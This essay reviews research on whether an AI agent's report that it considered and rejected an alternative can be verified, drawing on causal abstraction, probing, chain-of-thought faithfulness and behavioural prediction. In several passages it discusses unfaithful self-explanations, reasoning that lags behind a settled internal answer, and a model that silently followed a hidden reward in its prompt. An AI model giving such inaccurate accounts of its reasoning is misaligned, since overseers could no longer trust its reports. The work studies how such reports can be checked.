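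Freezing can also produce a result that many people would find hard to accept. In another version of the coffee story, the assassin adds poison only because the bodyguard has added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. Under every version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, the antidote is then a cause of the victim's survival. Similarly, an agent may bring up the shared file only because it already has an objection to it, so that b = r. With b frozen at 1, removing the objection makes B win, and the report passes. Without the freeze, removing the objection also removes the option, and A wins. The agent did consider the shared file and reject it for that reason, but an engineer would be wrong to infer that it would have edited the file if no other service had used it. A researcher should therefore publish the results both with and without the freeze.

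### Choices made with probabilities

A language model gives every option some probability. The usual way to convert scores to probabilities is to raise e to the power of each score and divide by the total. In network 1, this gives A about 63%, B 23% and C 14%. With r = 0, B rises to 69% and A falls to 25%. In networks 2 and 3, B's score is 0 but its probability is still about 10%, so a model may by chance choose an option it never considered. A nonzero probability is therefore no evidence that an option was live.

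The deletion experiment is also more informative when a researcher can read the probabilities, because they may reveal an effect that doesn't change the choice. Setting b = 0 in network 1 lowers B's probability from 23% to 10%, although A remains the most likely choice. In the other two networks, B stays at 10%. The drop in network 1 shows that b contributed to B's probability, but not that B would ever have been chosen.

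It is harder to say whether r made the difference in one particular sampled run. Halpern and Pearl's equations are deterministic, and they allow for chance by putting probabilities on the background conditions. Here the background condition is a random draw between 0 and 1. Suppose draws below 0.63 give A, the next 0.23 give B, and the rest give C. With r = 0, draws below 0.25 give A and draws from there to 0.94 give B. A draw of 0.3 then gives A in the actual run and B with r = 0, but a draw of 0.1 gives A both times. About 60% of the draws that gave A would have given B with r = 0. If the program listed B before A when dividing up the interval, the figure would be 73%, though no outcome's probability would change.

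That difference comes from the sampling program, not the model's reasons, so it makes more sense to apply the conditions to the probabilities. Then B lost because of R if changing r would make B more probable than A, as it does in network 1. If the change only narrows the gap, R counted against B but was not decisive, and it would be more accurate for the report to say "partly because".

### From toy variables to activations

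Causal abstraction connects the toy model's variable b to a language model, which has only long lists of numbers. It is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly simplifies a complicated one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses it as a common framework for activation patching, ablation, steering and other methods.

Let L be the network and H the simple model. A map τ translates states of L into values of the variables in H, and a map ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. H correctly describes L if, for every intervention i in the permitted set,

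τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

On the left, the researcher changes the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, they translate the change first and then run the simple model. If the two always agree, H correctly predicts what the network would do under those interventions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement alone does not locate the variables. A constructive abstraction also assigns each variable in H its own separate group of variables in L.

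Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example small enough to check by hand. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. An obvious method uses a variable for whether the first two objects, x₁ and x₂, are the same. In a hand-built network, one neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₂ − x₁, with negative results replaced by 0. Both neurons are 0 when the objects are the same, and exactly one is positive when they differ, so the pair of neurons corresponds to the variable. Replacing both neurons' values with those from a run with a different first pair should change the network's answer exactly as the method predicts.

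Trained networks are rarely so tidy, because they spread information over many neurons that also serve other purposes. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the usual response, distributed alignment search. It uses gradient descent, the method by which networks themselves learn, to find the directions in activation space that behave like a given variable. In its standard form, the researcher learns a rotation φ of the activation h, replaces one or more of the rotated coordinates with values from another run, and rotates back:

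h′ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) with the chosen coordinates replaced)

The score is the proportion of such replacements after which the network gives the answer the simple model predicts. In a network trained on the task with the two pairs, researchers found no suitable groups of neurons, but a rotation was enough to reveal the expected variables.

The last row of the table now describes an intervention on a real model. The researcher replaces the coordinates for a with values from a run in which the agent's own file was not an option, keeps the coordinates for b from the original run, and checks which file the agent edits. This assumes that the coordinates labelled b are the model's state for editing the shared file.

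### Whether the mapping can be trusted

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) challenged that assumption. It proved that if φ can be any reversible function, then any algorithm that solves a task fits any network that solves it. The proof assumes that there are countably many possible inputs, that each layer preserves all the information in the input, that every possible output can be produced by some activation at each layer, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit in order. These assumptions are mild for a language model. Roughly, if an activation still contains the whole input, a sufficiently powerful φ can compute any variable the algorithm needs. It can then find an activation that produces the answer the algorithm requires, so φ performs the computation credited to the network.

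The experiments support this. The researchers used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is Juana. The proposed algorithm had a variable for the order in which the names appeared. With a powerful nonlinear map, this algorithm fitted Pythia language models perfectly even when their weights were random and they could not do the task. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most powerful map fitted it almost perfectly from the start of training. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model.

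Whether a report of a rejected alternative is true depends on whether the agent matches network 1 or network 2. On prompts where r = 1, both networks pick A when the own file is available and B when it is not. They differ only in whether b is already 1 when they pick A, and only an intervention on b can reveal this. If the researcher may choose any map, the same agent can match network 1 under one map and network 2 under another, so the same report can be true under one map and false under the other.

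In reply, Geiger and colleagues accept that the network does implement all those algorithms in a minimal sense, because each map gives a researcher real control over the output. But they argue that a good explanation also has to predict what the system will do in new cases, and contrived maps are unlikely to do that. The experiments support this argument, since the nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. A map for the coding agent should therefore work on projects, file names and wordings that were not used to fit it.

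The other common reply is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones, which can largely remove the freedom in choosing a map. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that if each high-level variable acts linearly and has at least one observed effect that depends on it alone, then the variable is fixed apart from its scale and zero point, like a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. But a restriction helps only if the model stores information that way. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves that optimally trained encoders are linear in the underlying variables when they have at least as many dimensions as there are variables, and generally nonlinear when they have fewer. Researchers commonly think language models hold more features than dimensions, which is the harder case. Even then, the paper shows that individual variables can be recoverable if only a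 few are active at a time.

Linearity alone is not enough, however. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a linear map can join two directions that are unrelated in the model, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that steers the output. In one experiment, they trained a map on the invented rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". The language model did not follow this rule, but swapping the coordinate the map had found made the subject's gender control the verb.

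They found the same problem with a more plausible variable, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Llama-3.1-8B gets 99.1% of these sums right. Rotations had failed to find a carry variable in it, but a slightly more flexible linear map found two dimensions where interventions changed the tens digit as predicted. Deleting those dimensions lowered accuracy only to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model could evidently add without them. Models sometimes compensate for deleted parts, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that it had not been using them.

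The same mistake could confirm a false report from the coding agent. Its activations probably contain one direction that separates projects where other services use the shared file from projects where none do, and another that makes the agent more likely to edit that file. A map that joins these directions would make the services look like the reason, even if the model never connected the two. A useful check is to delete the supposed reason from an ordinary run. If the reason is real and decisive, the choice should change, as it does when r is set to 0 in network 1. For the rejected option, the researcher has to start from a run with the winner removed and the option's state held at its actual value. If deleting that state then makes no difference, the map has probably found something other than the option.

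## Choosing the standard: written reasoning, behaviour or internal process

Most people who check an agent's report never look inside the model. An auditor searches the agent's written reasoning for a passage about the shared file. An engineer who wants to use the agent elsewhere asks what it will do in a project where no other service loads that file. They can disagree about whether the report is true without either being mistaken. Research on faithfulness has the same difficulty. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which different measures gave different results on the same data.

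A true report might have to match the model's written reasoning, its behaviour when circumstances change, or the internal process behind the choice. A sceptic would reply that words such as "considered" may have no definite meaning when applied to language models, in which case the report would have nothing to match.

### Written reasoning

On a textual standard, the agent's report is true if the model raised the shared file as an option in its written reasoning and then dropped it. Anyone with the transcript can check this, and two people who do will usually agree.

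There is also reason to think some deliberation takes place in the text. Attention reads only from lower layers, so a chain of internal steps can't be longer than the number of layers. To go further, the model has to write a token and read it back. If comparing the two files takes more steps than the layers allow, part of the comparison must pass through the text, though the text may carry it differently from how a person would read it.

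Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it accurately describes how the model made its decision, and causal faithfulness if the decision depended on the text of the explanation. Only text that comes before the decision can have causal faithfulness, but an explanation written afterwards can still have explanatory faithfulness.

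Written reasoning can also cause a choice but misdescribe why the model made it. Suppose the agent's reasoning ends, "Other services use the shared file, so I'll edit the service's own file." The model might just copy the last file it mentioned, so the edit would depend on the text but not on the reason given in it. Alternatively, one internal process might produce both the reasoning and the edit. The reasoning could then describe the choice accurately even though deleting it wouldn't change the edit.

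*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested for causal faithfulness by cutting the reasoning short or adding mistakes to it. On some tasks the models relied heavily on the text, and on others they did not use it at all. If a model ignores a planted mistake, its answer did not depend on that passage, but the original passage may still have been a true description.

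Under the textual standard, the auditor only has to compare the report with the transcript. The standard requires neither kind of faithfulness, so a report can pass even if the written comparison had no effect on the choice.

### Answers that settle before the text does

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model's written reasoning lags behind its internal state. They gave two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, four-option multiple-choice questions. The questions came from a version of MMLU, which mainly tests recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

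The researchers used three methods to predict the model's final answer at successive points in its reasoning. A probe used the activations up to that point. In forced answering, they cut the reasoning off and made the model choose immediately. A monitor, another language model, read only the text so far and named the answer the model had reached, if any. The probe had to combine activations from many positions. Probes that used a single position were right at most 31.85% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, according to *Reasoning Theater*, a summary from Goodfire, where most of the researchers work. The best combined probe averaged 87.98% on MMLU across all points in the reasoning.

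On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were often right from the beginning, while the monitor caught up later. The researchers measured this by comparing how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. A difference near 0 means that they rose together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227. DeepSeek-R1's text therefore kept pace with its internal state on the hard GPQA-Diamond questions but not on the easier MMLU ones. In 215 of its 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence in one answer stayed at or above 90% throughout.

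One MMLU question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". Before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything, the probe predicted with more than 90% confidence that the model would answer B. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. A report that the model had considered and rejected A, C and D would have been true by the textual standard.

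The same report is doubtful by the internal standard, because the written comparison seems to have made no difference to which option the model preferred. But the question listed the other options, and they may have competed with B while the model was reading it. The probe shows that B was ahead early, but not whether the model would have chosen D if B had been missing.

An early readout can also mislead, because a probe that seems to have found a decision may instead have found the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) that just before a model names an option, its activations must contain whatever it needs to write that name. On an artificial reasoning task, they read the activations of Qwen3.5-4B immediately before it mentioned a wrong option. Their probe identified the option about to appear 96.6% of the time, but the final answer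 only 22.1% of the time, barely above the 18.6% expected by chance.

This is unlikely to explain the "New World Order" case, because the probe kept predicting B while the model was naming the other options. Han and colleagues also found the opposite pattern when they tested a different model on MMLU with a probe that could read the whole text so far. The final answer was much easier to decode than the option the model would mention next. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) raises the further objection that a probe may find an answer the model would not yet give if asked. Forced answering largely avoids this problem because the model itself has to choose. The evidence that DeepSeek-R1 often settles easy questions early is therefore fairly strong.

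Some of the model's reasoning was genuine, though. It reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realization more than twice as often in the less confident responses, at 0.045 times per step compared with 0.020. These moments did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's reading. If a coding agent writes "wait, other services use this file", that is modest evidence that it was uncertain at some point in the run, but not that it changed its preference when it wrote those words. Goodfire adds that calling reasoning "performative" does not mean that the model is being deceptive.

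Choices of action, which are closer to the coding agent's, show both patterns. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could use a model's activations to predict whether it would call a tool before it generated any text. Steering along the direction they found reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the reasoning often justified the new choice. In *Why2Speak* (2026), by contrast, a probe did no better than a text-only baseline for at least the first three-quarters of the reasoning. By the end it scored 0.976 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but it may have been picking up a decision that the model had already written down.

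How easy a task is depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues found that the gap between internal state and text was smaller in smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 on the same questions. More tasks will be easy for more capable models, so a passage that weighs several options will probably become weaker evidence that the model chose between them while writing it.

### Behaviour

By a behavioural standard, the agent's report is true if it correctly predicts what the agent does when circumstances change. "I rejected it because other services use it" suggests that the agent would edit the shared file if no other service used it. An engineer can test this without access to the activations, and the result is what people most need to know when deciding where to use the agent.

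Philosophers have long debated whether behaviour is enough to work out what someone believes, wants and means. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes radical interpretation, the project of working these out from scratch. Donald Davidson, who named the project in 1973, allowed the interpreter to use only behaviour, while David Lewis allowed every physical fact about the person. If Davidson's restriction is right, an account of the agent that predicts its behaviour well does not need support from its activations.

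Models seem consistent enough for this kind of interpretation. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that attributing beliefs to highly capable models predicts their behaviour well, though this worked less well for early models. The paper acknowledges that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that the models believe anything.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' explanations of their own decisions help predict what they do. They gave 18 models yes-or-no questions from seven datasets on health, business and ethics. For example, a model might read a patient's details, judge whether the patient had heart disease, and explain its answer. The researchers then found a similar case in the same dataset, differing in at most two details. Five other models predicted the first model's answer to the new case,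 once with the explanation of its earlier answer and once without. The study used 7,000 pairs of cases.

Their measure, normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations provide:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain would be 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. In absolute terms, the explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

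Any sensible explanation might have helped, so the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain was smaller in every case. For example, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. Models therefore have some advantage in explaining themselves. Part of it may come from seeing their own reasoning, but Gemma 3 models also had an advantage, and they do not reason before answering.

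Between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. Mayne and colleagues call this egregious unfaithfulness in their online summary. The rate was highest for the smallest models and was 7.7% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, but the rate may not have fallen, because the study found no clear relationship between size and faithfulness among these companies' models.

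One of these misleading explanations was a report of a rejected alternative. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and said it was following a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. By the behavioural standard, the reason it gave for rejecting the swerve was false. If its written reasoning had contained the same argument, the report would have been true by the textual standard.

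### Why prediction does not show consideration

An explanation can predict a model's behaviour even if the model never considered the alternative it reports rejecting. In Mayne and colleagues' comparison, explanations from other families of models provided 88% to 95% of the predictive gain that self-explanations did. Those models had no part in the original decision, so their explanations could not have drawn on what happened during it. The explanations helped because they identified factors likely to matter.

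The remaining advantage need not come from a record of the decision either. Mayne and colleagues note that a model may have learned facts about itself in training. An agent that had learned it avoids changing shared files could correctly predict that it would leave one alone, and give the right reason, without drawing on anything that happened in the current run.

The study also could not test whether the alternative had come up at all, because each question presented both possible answers. The coding agent was given no list of options, so it would have had to think of the shared file itself.

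Chalmers distinguishes between dispositional states, which can be inactive, and occurrent states, which are active at a particular time. Someone asleep can still believe that Paris is the capital of France without thinking about it. Similarly, "would edit the shared file if nobody else used it" describes a disposition, while "considered editing the shared file" describes an event. The network in which b = 1 − r has the disposition without the event, so its report of having considered the edit is false but would pass every behavioural test that changes the number of services.

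### The internal process

On the internal standard, the agent's report is true only if, in the run it describes, the model's internal states met the conditions for presence, liveness, losing, and losing for the stated reason.

Barez and colleagues defend a standard of this kind for explanations in general. They require the steps of an explanation to be causally relevant, so that changing a step could change the conclusion, and the conclusion to depend on those steps. The explanation must also be complete, meaning that it includes every critical cause, but it can be a simplified causal model that doesn't describe every computation.

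A report that gives only one of two reasons for rejecting an option can still be true, so the standard should not require completeness. Zaman and Srivastava make a similar criticism in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* of tests that classify reasoning as unfaithful when it omits a hint that affected the answer. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed such a test was faithful by other measures.

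The internal standard is the hardest to apply because it requires access to activations, and because a researcher may choose a map that picks out a state the model does not use. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for counting an internal state as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Accuracy matters less for a considered option, since a model can consider doing something that it never does. Use matters just as much, and the condition for liveness already covers it.

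The effort is worthwhile when someone must rely on a model in untested conditions. Two agents can behave alike in every project an engineer tries and still differ in why they leave the shared file alone. If one counts services and the other follows the user's wording, they will behave differently when a user names the shared file by mistake.

### Whether "considered" applies at all

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) object to calling the text before an answer "reasoning" or "thinking". They argue that these names suggest the text resembles the steps a person would take, and so create false confidence that it explains how the model works. If they are right, a passage that looks like someone weighing two files may be useful to the model without being a comparison.

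Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, treats the issue as a question of which words are appropriate. We learned to use "belief" for creatures that find things out and then change what they do. A person can go and see whether a pot is full of water, but a model that only converses cannot. Shanahan thinks we can use the word with less caution as a system gains more ways to act. By this argument, "considered" suits a coding agent better than a plain chatbot, because the agent can open the shared file, see which services load it and change its plan.

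There may also be no fact about exactly what a model considered. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that many slightly different propositions can describe the same belief, and that nothing deeper may settle which is right. For example, the option the agent considered might be described as "editing the shared file", "raising the timeout for every service" or "changing the default", and its activations and behaviour might fit all three equally well.

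Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that language models lack the intentions that literal meaning requires. When a person says "bat", for example, their intention determines whether the word means the animal or the piece of sports equipment. If they are right, the agent's report would be neither true nor false. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) replies that this view requires too much for language to count as meaningful, even though it is hard to attribute communicative intentions to chatbots.

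An engineer can check a report without settling that dispute. An ordinary program that prints "disk full" has no intentions, but we can still check whether the disk is full. Similarly, we can interpret the agent's sentence as an English reader would and check whether it fits what happened in the model.

Functionalists accept that something in a model could in principle count as considering an alternative, because they define a mental state by its causes and effects, not by what it is made of. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many functionalist theories imply that language agents have beliefs and desires, but concedes that this depends on which causes and effects a theory requires. Language agents would qualify under a theory based only on dispositions, but might not under one that requires an organization like that of human psychology.

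In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend attributing belief and desire to models under certain conditions, but urge more caution about conscious experience. They also respond to sceptics who point to models' strange failures. For instance, a model may miscount the letters in "strawberry" because it receives tokens instead of letters, which is more like a problem of perception than of thought.

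Chalmers tries to avoid the dispute by using broader terms. A thermostat can represent the temperature and have a target without having a mind, and he suggests describing AI systems with similarly undemanding versions of belief and desire. He has also proposed the term "quasi-belief". Congdon (2025) notes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers presents this as a stipulated definition, not a discovery about belief.

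The conditions for a rejected alternative can work in the same way. They specify what an option's internal state has to do, so a sceptic can accept that a model meets them and still refuse to call the result "considering". The wording still matters, because readers may take "considered" to imply conscious thought, which the conditions don't cover. If two equally good descriptions of the model lead to different conclusions about whether the report is true, researchers should publish both instead of calling the report true or false.

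### Which standard to use

Suppose three agents make the same edit and then give the same report about the shared file. Agent 1 always edits whichever file the user names, but its written reasoning mentions the other services. Agent 2 writes no reasoning and considers the shared file only when no other service uses it. Agent 3 also writes no reasoning, but it considered editing the shared file and decided against it because other services use it.

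| | Written reasoning | Behaviour | Internal process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | True | False | False |
| Agent 2 | False | True | False |
| Agent 3 | False | True | True |

Agent 1's report matches its transcript, but removing the other services would not change its edit. Agent 2's report correctly predicts that removing them would change its edit, but it describes a consideration that never took place. Agent 3's report correctly describes its internal process, but nothing in the transcript supports the report.

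The right standard depends on what the answer is for. For an audit of a transcript, the right standard is the written reasoning. A company might require its agents to write down at least one alternative before they change a live system, and Agent 1 has met that requirement. The auditor should report that the agent discussed the shared file in its reasoning, which is a claim about the text.

Behaviour is the right standard when the engineer wants a forecast. The engineer should change the conditions that are likely to vary in practice and check whether predictions made with the report are better than those made without it, as Mayne and colleagues did. A report that passes this test is useful for similar cases, whoever or whatever produced it.

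The internal process is the right standard for a claim about deliberation, such as "it considered the shared file" or "that is why it held back". If nobody can examine the activations, the claim remains open, even when the transcript and the forecasts both support it. Researchers often rely on the written reasoning instead. Barez and colleagues reviewed 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning and estimated that 217 of them treated the text as an account of the model's internal computation, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

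## Testing whether the alternative was represented

The agent that left the shared file alone may or may not have internally represented editing it. There is no edit to examine, and often no written reasoning, so a researcher has to look for that representation in the activations.

### Choosing a target and a position

The target has to be precise enough to check. "The shared file" is too broad, because the agent will represent the file just from having read it. "Raising the timeout by editing the shared file" is better, because a researcher can build some projects where that would work and others where it wouldn't, then check whether the reading changes. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) requires a reading to change with the alternative in this way. It also requires controls for anything that could be inferred from the prompt, the choice or the list of candidates, and evidence that the instrument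 can find things already known to be there.

Sion first planned to give a model small symbolic mazes and look for the final state on the path it did not take. But in all 300 pilot mazes, that state had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a program that just looked for the smallest number would have passed the test. Sion dropped this target before recording any activations for the study.

The position matters as much. It has to come after the agent has read enough to think of the shared file and before its preferred edit stops changing. The last token before the answer is convenient but may be too late. In Sion's mazes, a simple probe could already read the model's choice there with an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00, depending on the layer. An alternative found at that point might be left over from a finished comparison, or might have come up only after the model had settled on its choice.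 Forced answering, which Boppana and colleagues used, can help find an earlier position because it shows when the model's preferred answer stops changing.

### Information about an unused path

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for unchosen options in small models they had trained to find paths. Each problem listed the connections in a network of numbered nodes, in random order, and the model had to write a route from node 1 to node 2. Two routes were correct. A decoy route of the same length also started at node 1 but ended at a different node. For problems the model solved, the researchers tested whether its activations before it wrote its route contained more information about the correct route it didn't write than about the decoy.

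Raw activations are too large to compare directly. For a short problem they came to about 590,000 numbers on average. The researchers trained a network to compress them into one of 256 codes, from which a second network could roughly rebuild the original, and they compressed the routes in a similar way. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated the mutual information:

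I(Z_A; Z_B) = Σ p(z_a, z_b) log [ p(z_a, z_b) / (p(z_a) p(z_b)) ]

This measure is zero if knowing one code doesn't help predict the other, and it rises the more it helps. The table gives the ratio of the information about the unused correct route to the information about the decoy. Short routes had two nodes between start and goal, and long ones had four. Multi-token training rewards a model for predicting several upcoming tokens instead of only the next one.

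| Training | Ratio, short routes | Problems solved | Ratio, long routes | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Multi-token | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

Every ratio is above 1. The prompt also listed the decoy's connections, so simply repeating the prompt would not favour the correct route. The method also avoids a common objection to probes, that a powerful probe may work out an answer the model never computed.

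However, the result may reflect only that the model encoded the neighbours of node 2, rather than a whole route. The last stop on each correct route appears next to node 2 in the prompt, and no node on the decoy does, so encoding those neighbours would give the model more information about the unused route than about the decoy. That would also fit the lower ratios on long routes, where the neighbour is a smaller part of the route.

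Mutual information is an average over many problems, so it can't show whether a model considered the other route on a particular occasion. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues treat only relative values as meaningful, so we can't tell from a ratio of 7.60 how much information there was. The models also had no reason to reject the unused route. Either route counted as correct in training, so a model had to give both some probability to predict the answers well. The coding agent, by contrast, supposedly turned down the option in its report because something was wrong with it.

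### Looking for the unchosen branch with a probe

A probe can give a reading for a single run, so it is better suited to checking one report. Sion's mazes were sets of rules with arbitrary labels for the states. The first move, A or B, led to one of two separate branches, each ending in a reward. Gemma-4-31B-it, an open model from Google, read the rules and answered with one letter. It chose correctly in 48 of 60 mazes that were four steps deep. Three other models had already done too badly on easier mazes to be worth studying.

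Sion recorded the activation just before the answer and trained a probe to pick out the second state on the unchosen branch from six candidates. The probe scored each candidate c by

s(c | z) = zᵀ U Vᵀ e(c)

where z is the activation, e(c) is the model's stored vector for the candidate's label, and U and V are the matrices that the probe learns. The mazes came in pairs with the same best move but a different unchosen branch, and the probe had to be right on both. Someone guessing at random would manage that about 2.8% of the time.

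Sion fixed the probe, the baselines and the pass mark before the main test, then opened a sealed set of 4,800 new mazes once. On the 293 pairs that qualified, the probe had an accuracy of 0.020. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, without activations or path tracing, scored 0.195. The probe needed to beat four baselines but beat only one, which scored zero.

Further analysis showed that the probe was at least partly to blame. It could not reliably identify even states that the prompt gave outright, such as the first state on the chosen branch. Sion then replaced the stored vectors with Gemma's activations from where each label appeared in the prompt. On the earlier development mazes, accuracy for the unchosen state rose to about 0.69 on pairs.

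### Reconstruction by elimination

A probe that looked directly for the state on the branch Gemma rejected had an accuracy of 0.688. This doesn't show that Gemma had represented that branch, because the probe could have relied entirely on information about the branch Gemma chose. These mazes had exactly two states at the second step, one on each branch, so anyone who has both labels and knows which state is on the chosen branch also knows which is on the other. Sion built a control that identified the chosen state and then named the remaining one, and it scored higher than the probe, at 0.818.

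A study of the coding agent would have the same problem if it compared only two files. A probe could distinguish runs in which the agent rejected the shared file from runs in which it rejected the service's own file just by detecting which file the agent is about to edit. Testing the probe on more projects wouldn't help, because the rejected file could still be inferred from the chosen one in every project.

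Sion fixed the design by giving the unchosen branch two equally long continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. In the paired maze, the reward and the dead end switched places, while the best move, the chosen branch and the set of labels stayed the same. As a result, knowing the choice no longer revealed which continuation led to the reward.

Sion also put the rules that differed after the places where Gemma read the two labels. Attention draws only on earlier positions, so the activations at those places should be identical in both mazes, and a check confirmed that they were. Now suppose that a decoder g receives only the choice a*, the two candidates u and v, and the activations k(u) and k(v) at their labels. Its input is the same in both mazes, so

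g(a*, {u, v}, k(u), k(v))

gives the same answer in both. The correct answer is u in one maze and v in the other, so g can be right in at most one of them. Over balanced pairs, its accuracy can't exceed 0.5. A probe that reliably does better must be using something else, which here means the activation just before the answer.

Sion scored the probe on each maze separately, with chance at 0.5. The original plan was to count a pair as a success if the probe was right in both mazes, and to treat 0.25 as chance. That was too low, because a probe that always gives opposite answers in the two mazes, but assigns them at random, will be right in both half the time. In simulations, such a probe passed the planned test every time.

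The first attempt gave 0.479. Sion did not treat this as evidence about Gemma, because the probe had also failed a sensitivity check. It identified the first state on the chosen branch from twelve candidates only 39.9% of the time, below the required 80%. With more mazes and a different layer, it scored 88.6% on that check, and its accuracy for the continuation of the chosen branch was 0.756. Its accuracy for the unchosen branch was 0.521 (p = 0.18), not reliably better than guessing.

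When the differing rules came before the labels instead, the activations at the labels could differ between the two mazes, and the probe's accuracy on the unchosen branch rose to 0.703. A decoder given only those activations scored 0.445, so the probe seems to have succeeded by combining them with the activation before the answer.

The result of 0.521 doesn't show that Gemma ignored the other branch. Sion treated it as exploratory and did not run a sealed test, because even 600 more families of mazes would have given only about a 35% chance of detecting such a small effect. But information about the other branch could plausibly have been missing, because a model can find the best move by starting from the largest reward and working back to A or B. It would then choose correctly without following the other branch, and a report that it had considered that branch would be false.

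A similar design could work for the coding agent. Two projects could each contain a shared file and a deployment script. In one project, changing the shared file would also raise the timeout, and in the other, changing the script would. The agent edits the service's own file both times. If a probe picks out the shared file in one project and the script in the other, the difference can't come from the edit, which was the same in both. Sion's whole study cost about four dollars in computing, so such an experiment need not be expensive.

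### Reading activations as words

A probe can find only what someone has trained it to find, so it would miss an option that the agent considered but nobody else thought of. Two newer methods turn activations into words without needing a list of candidate options.

The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimates which words an activation tends to make a model say, either immediately or later. The researchers calculate how a tiny change to the activation at layer ℓ and position t would change the final-layer activation at position t′, which is the same position or a later one. These effects form a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian. They then average it over positions and a thousand texts:

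J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ], with t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual last step:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the vector, W_U gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging matters because an activation may push the model towards a word for reasons specific to one text, while the average keeps the general tendency.

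The lens produces a ranked list of single tokens, so it might show "shared" but cannot show "edit the shared configuration file". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to score longer phrases against an activation. One useful check from the paper is to keep the candidate phrases fixed, swap in a different activation and see whether the ranking changes. The lens is also noisy in roughly the first third of a model's layers, and it typically captures no more than a tenth of the activation variance.

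A natural language autoencoder produces whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made two copies of the model they wanted to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training minimizes the average squared error

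E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

where h is the original activation, z is the description and AR is the reconstructor. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variance.

One of their examples comes close to showing a rejected option. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. According to the descriptions of its activations, it had been weighing both kinds of answer before committing to one. The researchers then edited the descriptions to say that even numbers brought a penalty and turned the difference into a steering vector, which made the model give odd numbers more often.

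The steering result supports the descriptions' claims about the reward. It doesn't test whether the model was "weighing" two options, because the model could have switched to odd numbers without comparing them.

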